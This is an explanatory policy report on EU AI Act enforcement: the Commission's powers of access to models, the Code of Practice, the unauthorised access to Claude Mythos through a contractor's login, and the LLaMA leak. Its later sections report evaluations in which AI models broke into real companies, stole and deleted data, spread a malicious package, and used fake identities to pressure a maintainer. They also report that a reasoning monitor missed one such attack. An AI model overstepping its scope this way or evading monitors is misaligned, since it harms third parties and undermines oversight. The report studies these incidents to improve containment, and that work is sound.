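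The Regulation leaves open whether "access to model weights" means working with them on the provider's servers or receiving a copy, which is much riskier. etailment reported that the Commission is in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about the secure test environments it is building. If copies of the weights are stored there, those environments become another target for thieves, and they could hold several companies' models at once.

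The access powers changed little between the draft and the final text. The Commission invited comments on the draft from 12 March to 9 April 2026. The draft already covered APIs, source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). It also included safeguards for the integrity and confidentiality of evaluations, as LexisNexis noted in *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings*. The final text gives providers at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, up from 14 in the draft, but still limits the answer to 50 pages.

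The argument over who should check providers continued after the Regulation took effect. In September, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called for industry-led safety standards developed alongside government oversight (Borak, 2026, *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*). In November, three civil-society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, pointed out in an open letter to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing use and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The two positions are partly compatible, since industry can help define a good test, but the Commission still needs a way to find out whether a provider ran it.

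### Experts, secrecy and logging

The Commission can choose experts through a public call for applicants, from a standing list drawn up after such a call, or through public procurement. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly.

When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contract with an AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. A contract doesn't automatically disqualify a candidate. Disqualifying everyone with such a contract would exclude much of the field, because evaluators such as Apollo Research gain their experience through agreements with providers.

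Experts must keep what they learn confidential, and the Regulation binds them to the professional secrecy rule in the EU's treaties. It also applies Article 78(2) of the AI Act to them, which lets authorities request only strictly necessary data and requires them to protect it and delete it once they no longer need it. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess whether they have, or have access to, information security protocols. The expert must maintain suitable protocols throughout, but the Regulation sets no minimum standard for them.

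These duties replace many of the contract clauses on which voluntary access depends. The Regulation omits most of the technical controls that Hurel and colleagues recommend, including environments that no file can leave, hardware login keys and logins that expire automatically. It does require the Commission to specify how long any live sharing of information through an API will last. Otherwise, protection depends on the conditions the Commission writes into each decision.

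The Regulation is much more precise about protecting confidential documents in the Commission's file. A provider facing a fine can ask to see the file, which may include other companies' confidential documents. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may read the unredacted versions. They may not pass the contents to the provider, and the Commission can require them to read the documents on its premises. The Commission could write similar terms into a decision on access to model weights.

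Under one clause, the Commission may order a provider to disable any logging that could track or record the Commission's access, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. The Commission has good reason to want this, because a provider that can read the test questions could train the model to pass them, or learn what the investigators suspect. But the clause conflicts with ordinary security practice, since a provider would use the same logs to notice that someone had stolen an evaluator's login.

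A log that the provider can't read would serve both purposes. The Commission or a third party could keep it and search it for signs of theft. The Regulation permits this but doesn't require it.

### The voluntary Code of Practice

Providers can also show that they meet the Act's duties by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Its chapter on frontier models, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, asks signatories to secure their models and to let outsiders test them. The experts who led the drafting assumed the chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 providers.

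Commitment 6 requires an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection for their models and their physical infrastructure". Signatories must name the attackers they intend to withstand, including insiders. An appendix lists measures for protecting unreleased weights, such as a register of every device that stores them, encryption, and restrictions on who can access them through an interface. A provider may substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives. The commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

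Appendix 3.5 requires "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" to test the model in addition to the provider's own staff. They must receive "adequate access, information, time, and other resources". Under Appendix 3.4, this may include activations, gradients, the raw scores behind each word, the model's written reasoning and a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. It describes 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

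There are two exemptions from external evaluation. The first covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model for the risk in question. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code was published, or have completed a full risk assessment and had its report delivered to the AI Office. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on the relevant benchmarks, allowing for a negligible margin, and the provider must not foresee it causing harm in a materially different way.

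This saves scarce evaluators from retesting a model that has barely changed. But the provider makes the comparison, and outside evaluators may never have tested a reference model that predates the Code. The Code also doesn't appear to stop a provider from using each exempted model as the reference for the next one, so a series of negligible increases in capability could add up to a significant one.

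The other exemption applies when a provider can't find a qualified evaluator. The provider must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Evaluators qualify only if they have "appropriate" information security protocols, so a provider that interprets "appropriate" strictly will find fewer qualified evaluators and can meet the conditions for the exemption more easily.

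The Code requires signatories considering heightened access for evaluators to "take into account the potential risks to model security that this can entail" and put appropriate security measures in place. Signatories may also require background checks on evaluators who could read or alter unreleased weights. Because the Code requires security measures in the same sentence as the quoted phrase, the better reading is that a provider should secure the evaluation first and reduce access only if a serious risk remains. A provider could still argue that the phrase lets it treat less access as adequate because more would be dangerous.

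Once a model is on the market, signatories must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to its most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories can provide this access through an API, on their own premises or on hardware they supply. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

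The Code provides for much less outside scrutiny of the provider's security. It calls for independent security reviews "if internal expertise is inadequate", so a provider that considers its own team competent, even wrongly, can avoid them.

### Where the provider still decides

A test under the Code leaves the provider in charge of several decisions that the Commission would make under Article 92.

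| Question | Under the Code | Under Article 92 |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the evaluator? | The provider, which explains its choice | The Commission; the provider may object |
| Who decides how much access is enough? | The provider, guided by the word "adequate" | The Commission, within what is appropriate to the evaluation |
| What may the provider record? | No test inputs or outputs without the evaluator's permission | Any logging that the Commission doesn't order it to disable |
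| Who reports to the AI Office? | The provider, with any available evaluators' reports | The Commission's staff or its experts |
| What excuses a missing test? | Either of the two exemptions | No listed exemption |

Under the Code, the AI Office learns about the test mainly from the Model Report, which the provider writes to justify the release. The report must explain what access and resources the evaluators received, unless the provider arranges for the evaluators to tell the Office directly. Direct reporting is better for verification, but the provider chooses whether to use it. The provider must also attach any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality duties allow.

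The report must contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If a model misbehaves in 5% of test runs, five random samples will show no misbehavior 77% of the time (0.95⁵). The Office would need 59 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance. It can ask for more samples, but the provider would still draw them.

### How the Commission has used its powers

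The Commission used Article 91 within weeks. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had received requests, so Mondaq's date of 29 August for the first requests must be too late. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions on safety and about twenty received questions on copyright. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that the Commission also sent guidance on how to run an external evaluation.

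According to a Euractiv report relayed in Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), the Commission's safety questions included how providers prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give external evaluators, and what they do with the evaluators' recommendations. A provider that cites security as a reason for limiting access would therefore have to describe both its security and its restrictions to the Commission.

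The companies had answered by November, and the AI Office was analysing their replies. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that had escaped their test environments, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models were involved and how the companies had changed their practices, as Diário de Notícias reported in *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk.

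In July, officials said that both companies had told them about incidents before the incidents became public, according to a report carried by Euronext. By November, Virkkunen was saying that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. Her second point is a strong argument for moving on to direct evaluation, because a request for information can recover only what the provider knows.

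No access decision under Article 92 had become public by 24 November 2026. The open letter to EU leaders asked the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The Office may not have enough staff for this. When the Code came out, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff.

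### Could a provider refuse on security grounds?

An outright refusal would probably be unlawful. Article 92 says that providers "shall supply the information requested", and neither the article nor the Regulation contains an exception for security. To address the risk of leaks, the law requires the Commission and its experts to keep the information secret and protect it, but it gives providers no right to withhold a model if they consider those protections too weak.

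The provider has more room to argue about the form of access. Access must be appropriate to the evaluation, so the provider could object to handing over weights when the Commission only wants to know whether the model refuses harmful requests, which an auditor can investigate with queries. The Regulation also forbids only technical and other constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". It would often allow supervised rooms, strong login checks and a ban on copying files, provided that they don't contradict the terms of the decision. It would not allow a provider to limit an auditor to a few hundred queries when investigating a suspected backdoor.

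A provider could make these points in a structured dialogue, if the Office holds one, or request more time before the deadline expires. It can also object to an expert, but only on the grounds that the expert doesn't meet the Act's criteria of expertise, independence, and the ability to work diligently, accurately and objectively. The criteria don't include information security, though the Commission may dismiss an expert who fails to protect confidential material. The Commission has few obligations when a provider objects. It may end the appointment if the provider's evidence "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't qualify, and the Regulation doesn't say that the evaluation pauses while the Commission considers the objection.

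Providers could also dispute access on grounds other than security. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches in the cases of agents that hacked other firms. If the Act doesn't cover models that a provider is still testing internally, the provider could refuse access to them on that ground. A foreign law could also forbid a provider to export its weights. The Code lets signatories redact their Model Reports where national security laws require it, but the Regulation has no matching clause for access, so the provider might have to break one law to obey the other.

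A provider's last resort would be the EU's courts. A legal challenge doesn't automatically suspend a Commission decision, but judges can suspend one temporarily if it threatens serious and irreparable harm. The provider would have the best chance of stopping an order to send a copy of the weights to the Commission, because a leaked copy can't be recalled. An order to let experts work with the weights on the provider's own servers would be much harder to stop.

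## Claude Mythos: a regulator kept waiting and a leak through a contractor

The Commission's most difficult negotiation over voluntary access concerned Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and considered too dangerous to sell openly. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, did not get to test a version of it until September. On the day of the announcement, a handful of people in a private online forum reportedly gained access to the model with a contractor's login. Providers who want to keep auditors out can cite this incident as proof that outside access leads to leaks, so it matters what happened and who the contractor was.

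### A release for selected partners

Anthropic said Mythos was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that criminals could do great damage with it. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), the first version, Mythos Preview, found thousands of unknown flaws during testing, across every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, most of them members of a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers had a comparable tool. The members included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and about 40 organisations that Anthropic did not name.

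The UK's AI Security Institute also tested Mythos Preview and published its assessment about a week after the announcement. It found a significant advance on earlier models but could not say for certain whether Mythos could break into well-defended systems, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. EU authorities had far less information. Politico spoke to officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies, and only Germany's agency confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic, though it had not yet tested the model.

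The Decoder attributes the difference largely to capacity. The British institute had £100 million in public funding and more than 100 technical staff, and had already tested at least 16 models. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff but had struggled to hire.

In April, the Commission could not compel access, and it also could not be sure that the AI Act applied. Laura Caroli, who worked on drafting the Act, told Politico that the EU was on the sidelines because Anthropic had not released the model on the European market. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* found it unclear whether the Act covers a model that is blocked in the EU but used to hack European systems. Anthropic could probably also have relied on the Act's exemption for research and testing before release.

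### Five months of talks

By May the Commission had been trying for weeks to get access, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. Thirty members of the European Parliament wrote to Virkkunen calling for ENISA to be given access, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic declined a parliamentary committee's invitation to a public hearing, citing short notice. As the delay continued, Regnier said that the AI Office's powers would begin in August and that the Commission would then make sure it got access if it needed it, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

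At the end of May, Commission officials met Anthropic in San Francisco. Over the following weekend, the company told the Commission it would let ENISA join Project Glasswing, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The offer was to use the model for defence, on much the same terms as the banks and software companies already in the programme.

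The two sides then spent months arguing over the type and scope of ENISA's access. In *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, Pisonero Hernández cites a person close to the talks who said they still had to agree on a framework for "secure access" on the European side. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* also reported that the EU had to set up security safeguards before ENISA could start. After April, Anthropic had good reason to ask who would hold the logins and how they would protect them.

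The EU had its own security concern. The terms under discussion included how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used Mythos, according to a Financial Times report relayed in heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. An agency that uses a model on someone else's servers to search its own code for flaws may reveal those flaws to the servers' owner. An auditor who only wants to measure what a model can do could avoid this by testing it on dummy systems.

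The US government intervened at least twice. In May, White House officials rejected Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to several dozen more companies and organisations, citing security concerns, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in TechRadar's *EU to talk with Anthropic over access to Mythos AI Model*. The White House later restricted foreign access to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. It then eased the restrictions, but foreign institutions still did not know whether they could use Mythos, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). Leodex's *ENISA negotiates Mythos AI access amid US export controls* (2026) dates the restrictions to mid-June.

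On 10 September, 156 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview, Regnier confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. Anthropic's choices explain most of the first 53 days, up to the weekend of its offer, because it selected the early partners and left out every EU body. Responsibility for the other 103 days is harder to assign. Anthropic and the EU had not agreed on terms, and for part of the summer the American restrictions could have delayed ENISA's access even if they had. Anthropic declined to comment when ENISA received access.

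A shortage of European expertise can't explain the whole delay either. ENISA received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that ENISA had already received an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. The agency and OpenAI may therefore have been able to reuse the same terms. If so, a regulator could save considerable time by settling terms with each provider before it needs a particular model.

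### What ENISA received

Mythos 5 was a successor to the model that Anthropic had offered in May, but Anthropic already had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA will not get. An unnamed person cited by Business Standard said the UK's AI Security Institute did not get it either. Mythos 5.1 has different safeguards, so ENISA's results may not hold for it. The results will also be much less informative if the safety filters are on, and The Next Web pointed out that neither Anthropic nor the Commission has disclosed which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA is testing.

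ENISA was testing Mythos 5's cyber capabilities and security defences, according to The News International's *EU cybersecurity agency granted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model for testing* (2026). It got the model by agreement and was not carrying out an evaluation under Article 92 of the AI Act. The Next Web treats the case as one of the first examples of the AI Act at work and cites Article 55, but that article sets out what providers must do. A finding that Mythos 5 can break into a bank's network would help banks and might give the AI Office a reason to investigate, but it wouldn't show whether Anthropic guards the weights properly or follows its own safety framework.

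The Commission has not disclosed whether its new legal powers helped end the talks. They may have, since Anthropic knew that the Commission could soon try to demand what it had been asking for. But under the voluntary arrangement, Anthropic could still choose the version and had a say in every condition. An order under Article 92 could also create the conflict of laws discussed in the last section if the American restrictions returned.

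### The unauthorised access

Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), published on 21 April, relied on one unnamed person and on documents that Bloomberg had seen. The person said that a small group in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it and had used it regularly since. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reported that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the claim. The demonstration is fairly strong evidence that the group could use the model, but the claims about when and how the group gained access depend much more on the source's word.

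Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments", meaning a system that an outside contractor uses. According to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, the company had detected no breach beyond that environment and no compromise of its own systems. It made these statements within a day or so of the report, before it could have finished investigating, and does not appear to have published its findings.

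A member of the forum worked for a contractor and had working credentials. The group could guess where the model was from Anthropic's past habits, with help from an earlier data breach at another AI company. The Next Web describes this as a gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and the controls on a contractor's. In the RUSI taskforce's terms, it was a credential compromise, though the insider may have lent the login rather than had it stolen.

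The group's members could send queries to the model and read its answers. There is no public evidence that they reached the weights or Anthropic's core systems. Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models. That would make the incident considerably worse, but Anthropic hasn't confirmed it.

Whether the contractor was an evaluator matters to the dispute over auditors, but the evidence is thin. SiliconANGLE describes the firm as one "that evaluates Anthropic models", but *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) mentions only a third-party contractor. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* notes that Anthropic's vendors help with model development. Techopedia's *Anthropic's Locked-Down Mythos Model Hit by Access Claim* cites unnamed people who said the activity seemed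 linked to an external development platform.

These descriptions are compatible, because providers test their models throughout development and can pay contractors to do some of the testing. But a firm that scores a model's answers for Anthropic is a supplier, and doesn't check Anthropic's claims on anyone else's behalf. Even if SiliconANGLE is right, the case shows only that evaluation work can expose a model, not that an independent audit did.

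The incident also exposed a problem with detection. Two weeks passed between the announcement and Bloomberg's report, and Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote on 23 April that the group reportedly still had access. Its members had avoided offensive hacking tasks, reportedly so that Anthropic would not notice them. Monitoring for dangerous requests will miss an intruder who makes only harmless ones. To catch such an intruder, a provider also has to check whether the person using an account is the one it was given to.

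### Meta's LLaMA

The best-known leak of model weights happened three years earlier. In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters. Researchers at universities, companies and public bodies could apply to download the weights, and Meta approved applicants case by case under a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week after the announcement, someone posted the files on 4chan, a public message board. At two bytes per parameter, the largest model took up about 130 gigabytes, small enough to fit on an ordinary external drive.

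Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it could not delete those that people had already saved. By mid-March, hobbyists were running the smaller versions on laptops. Anthropic, by contrast, could end the unauthorised use of Mythos by closing the account or moving the model, because as far as anyone knows the weights never left its control.

LLaMA was much weaker than today's frontier models, and Meta wanted many researchers to use it. The recipients asked for the model to study it, not to audit Meta, and they received it on their own computers, where Meta could not monitor what they did with it.

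### Would a regulator's access leak too?

In April 2026, the outsider had a login that apparently worked remotely, and in 2023 the outsiders had copies. Neither case involved a regulator or supervised access. The two cases are good evidence that unsupervised accounts and copies leak, sometimes within days. They provide very little evidence about the risk from an inspector who works in a monitored room on the provider's machines and takes out only notes that the provider has checked for secrets.

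A regulator can still choose a risky access arrangement, and its staff can be careless or have their passwords stolen like anyone else. If ENISA's staff use Mythos 5 through an ordinary login over the internet, their access has much the same weakness as the contractor's. A leak of weights from the Commission's planned test environments could be as irreversible as the LLaMA leak.

Different controls would have worked in each case:

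| Control | Unauthorised use of Mythos | Leak of LLaMA's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Each login opens only the models that the job requires | Would have stopped it, unless the contractor's job included Mythos | No effect, because Meta had approved the recipients |
| Logins work only with a physical key and on an approved machine | Would have made sharing much harder, though an insider could still let friends use his own screen | No effect once someone had downloaded the files |
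| The provider checks who is using each account | Would probably have shortened it | No effect after the download |
| The weights stay on the provider's servers | Apparently in place already; it limited the damage | Would have stopped it |
| Each recipient gets a copy with a hidden mark | Irrelevant, since nobody received a copy | Might have deterred or identified the leaker |
| Outsiders work in a supervised room without their own devices | Would have stopped it | Would have stopped it |

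These controls are all fairly ordinary, and the taskforce recommends several of them. Only the supervised room would have stopped both leaks, but it is also the most inconvenient. ENISA could probably do useful work with a physical login key, an approved machine and an account limited to Mythos 5, since tests of cyber capabilities mostly need queries and computing power. A regulator that wanted to inspect the weights would have a much weaker case for working remotely.

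Anthropic has since tightened its rules for some outside testers, after its models attacked real systems during evaluations. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* requires partners who run cyber evaluations to use an isolated environment with no internet access except a connection to the model, and to keep the keys that give access to the model outside that environment. Keeping the keys outside stops a model under test from taking them, but would do less to stop an employee from sharing their login.

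### How much risk one more outsider adds

The number of people with access matters as much as the controls. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people across the partner companies probably had access to Mythos, and that this made a leak nearly inevitable. He also said that China must already have the model, but his only evidence was that amateurs had gained access.

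Suppose that 2,000 people have logins and that each has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking access. Both numbers are invented. The chance of at least one leak is then 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86.5%. Adding ten testers at ENISA with the same individual risk would raise that chance by about 0.13 percentage points. If special interest from spies made each ENISA tester ten times as likely to leak, the increase would still be only about 1.3 points.

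The result depends on when the regulator gets access. If the same ten testers were the only outsiders with access, as they might be before a release, they would account for all of the outside risk, which would be about 1% at the lower rate and 9.6% at the higher one. A provider's security objection is therefore stronger for an unreleased model than for one that dozens of companies already use. The calculation also counts only the first leak, and a second could do more harm if it reached a hostile government rather than a group of hobbyists.

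By this reasoning, security was a weak reason to exclude ENISA altogether once Project Glasswing was running, though it was a good reason to insist on careful terms. The contractor's login apparently worked on the day Anthropic began limiting Mythos to selected partners. Tech Brew's *Random Discord group got Anthropic Mythos before CISA* (2026) pointed out that the group therefore had the model before CISA, America's cybersecurity agency.

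Anthropic has had other lapses that no auditor could have caused. Details of Mythos first became public because a security lapse left them in an openly accessible database, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. In October, AI agents reportedly entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). An auditor reviewing how Anthropic manages its suppliers, contractors and logins might have found some of these weaknesses without needing access to Mythos.

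## Security tests in which models attacked real companies

An outside test can do damage even if nobody leaks anything. Between January and July 2026, models from four providers broke into the systems of real organisations during cyber evaluations, which measure how well a model can attack computer networks. Irregular, an outside testing firm, built the environments for all of these evaluations. In late July, agents that the UK's AI Security Institute was testing also targeted real people and organisations.

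### Why a cyber evaluation is dangerous

In a capture-the-flag exercise, a common cyber evaluation, the evaluator hides a secret (the flag) on a simulated network and tells the model to break in and retrieve it. The evaluator usually turns off the classifiers, the filters that block hacking in the public product, so the test environment is the main protection for outsiders.

Anthropic has pointed out that these tests also favour models that probe their surroundings and work around obstacles, and that evaluators run them many thousands of times. Small risks add up over that many runs. Anthropic's first search for accidents covered 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had attacked a real system, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, another 100,000 runs would include about four more such attacks.

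### One firm's test environments, four providers

Irregular, formerly called Pattern Labs, is based in Tel Aviv and raised $80 million in September 2025, according to ComplexDiscovery. Its environments first made news on 30 July, when Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had attacked three organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the prompts told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. They did have access, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could look for the flag.

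Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.7 caused the most serious harm when it attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. The model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In a later assessment, Anthropic (2026) gave a more serious account, in which the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour and then used stolen credentials to get further into a security company's systems. An internal research model broke into an application at another company but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

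Anthropic began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. It had identified all three incidents by the next day, told Irregular and the two organisations it could reach on 27 July, and published its findings on 30 July. The response was fast, but neither organisation had noticed the intrusion, nor had Anthropic or Irregular. The Office of Rep. Casar (2026), in the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

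In August, while assembling transcripts for an investigation by METR, Anthropic found runs that its first search had missed. They included a January incident in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else of similar severity.

Irregular told the other providers in late July, including OpenAI on 29 July. Six days later, OpenAI's *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026) reported that one of the company's models had exploited a real website and used credentials found there. Meta confirmed on 5 August that its model Muse Spark had exploited a vulnerability at another company, according to a CNN report quoted in Willison's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Fortune (2026) credits the news site The Information with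 the first report, so Meta may have spoken only because a journalist already had the story.

Google took much longer to disclose that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a test in May. It confirmed this only in September, after a Wall Street Journal report, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. Google said it had notified the authorities and made sure the companies knew, and that the model had stopped in each case. Gemini reportedly retrieved no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*).

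Google saw no need for a public announcement because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). That is a poor reason for not disclosing the incident, because containment had failed and the model was already inside other companies' systems when it stopped. A regulator would have wanted to know in July that the last working safeguard was the model stopping on its own.

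| Tested model's provider | When the attack happened | Known harm | How it came to light | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April | Data taken and deleted at one company; malicious package on 15 systems; break-in at another company | Anthropic's transcript review, from 23 July | 30 July, a week after the review began |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | Break-ins at third parties | Work on transcripts for METR, in August | September |
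| OpenAI | Not disclosed | One website exploited | Irregular's notice on 29 July | 4 August, six days after the notice |
| Meta | Not disclosed | A vulnerability exploited at one company | Irregular's notice in late July | 5 August, about a week after the notice |
| Google | May | Three companies' systems entered | Irregular's notice in late July | September, about seven weeks after the notice |

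There may be fewer victims than the table suggests. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each describe a fictional target that shared its name with a real company, so models from three providers may have attacked the same company. According to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, Irregular has said that its customers' disclosures all stem from one issue in one evaluation scenario. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, which describes a different scenario for each of its first three incidents.

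Irregular has said little else publicly. According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), it denied that the incidents involved a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". In September, it said it had fixed all known issues weeks earlier. The denial is narrowly accurate, since the models used a connection that was already open. But the fault was so simple that it reflects badly on everyone involved, because a routine check of the connection before each test would probably have found it.

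### The UK institute's 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave the agents in its test internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also had the providers' classifiers switched off. The agents used the internet connection to act against outsiders. None tried to break into AISI's own systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

Between 25 and 28 July, AISI tested seven models on two simulated networks in 122 runs. In ten of these runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). These percentages are a poor guide to how often the models would misbehave elsewhere, because a single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts and files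 that an earlier one had left online.

In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to press a volunteer maintainer to approve the code. A maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm, though some actions had limited effects. It conceded that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

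AISI blamed its own test design for some of the agents' misbehavior. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed. The prompt named the systems that were in and out of scope. According to OpenAI's account, it did not tell the agents how they could use the open internet. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved.

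Nobody was watching the runs live, but on 28 July AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August and published its report the next day. Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) notes that some observers thought the danger of open internet access should have been obvious. But it also notes that AISI released some of its prompts, which OpenAI and Anthropic had not done. Anthropic later published the full transcript of Mythos 5's attack through the software package.

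AISI is among the world's most experienced public evaluators, so a similar accident could happen in the European Commission's planned test environments. A regulator's legal authority to demand a model does not prevent badly designed tests.

### New rules for test environments

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July and had resumed both internal and external ones by 31 August, with new conditions for outside testers. Besides following the isolation rules described in the last section, testers must verify the configuration before every evaluation and first have the model try to escape, under close supervision. They must also confirm that the task has a solution, because agents tend to look for a way round an impossible one. A monitor must follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and must alert a person and end the run if the model leaves its agreed scope.

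Evaluators must state in the prompt what the model may and may not do. Anthropic wants them to phrase the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment, because a false claim can lead a model to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

Clear instructions only partly prevent these attacks. When Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 transcripts with added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. But Mythos 5 kept attacking when Anthropic made the signs of a real network clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment (how well their behaviour matches what their makers intend). It now blames alignment as well, citing reasoning biased towards continuing the task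 and a reckless willingness to do harm to finish it.

Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the event, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the reasoning led it to treat the network as simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. An evaluator who checks transcripts only afterwards may therefore discover an attack late or not at all.

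In its August post, OpenAI said it would spend the following weeks reviewing how it identifies high-risk tests, agrees their scope and decides on requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. The review would also cover isolation, credential handling, monitoring, conditions for stopping a test and incident reporting. The post did not set any rules. OpenAI added that Irregular was preparing a white paper on how to run cyber evaluations securely.

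Governments have since issued non-binding guidance. On 16 October, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation. They advise operators to let agents connect only to approved addresses, through a monitored gateway, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Operators should also expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026). In November, the Australian Signals Directorate, a government security agency, published *Securing AI testing environments*. It recommends short-lived credentials and rehearsed emergency shutdowns, and warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

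### Who answers for a faulty environment?

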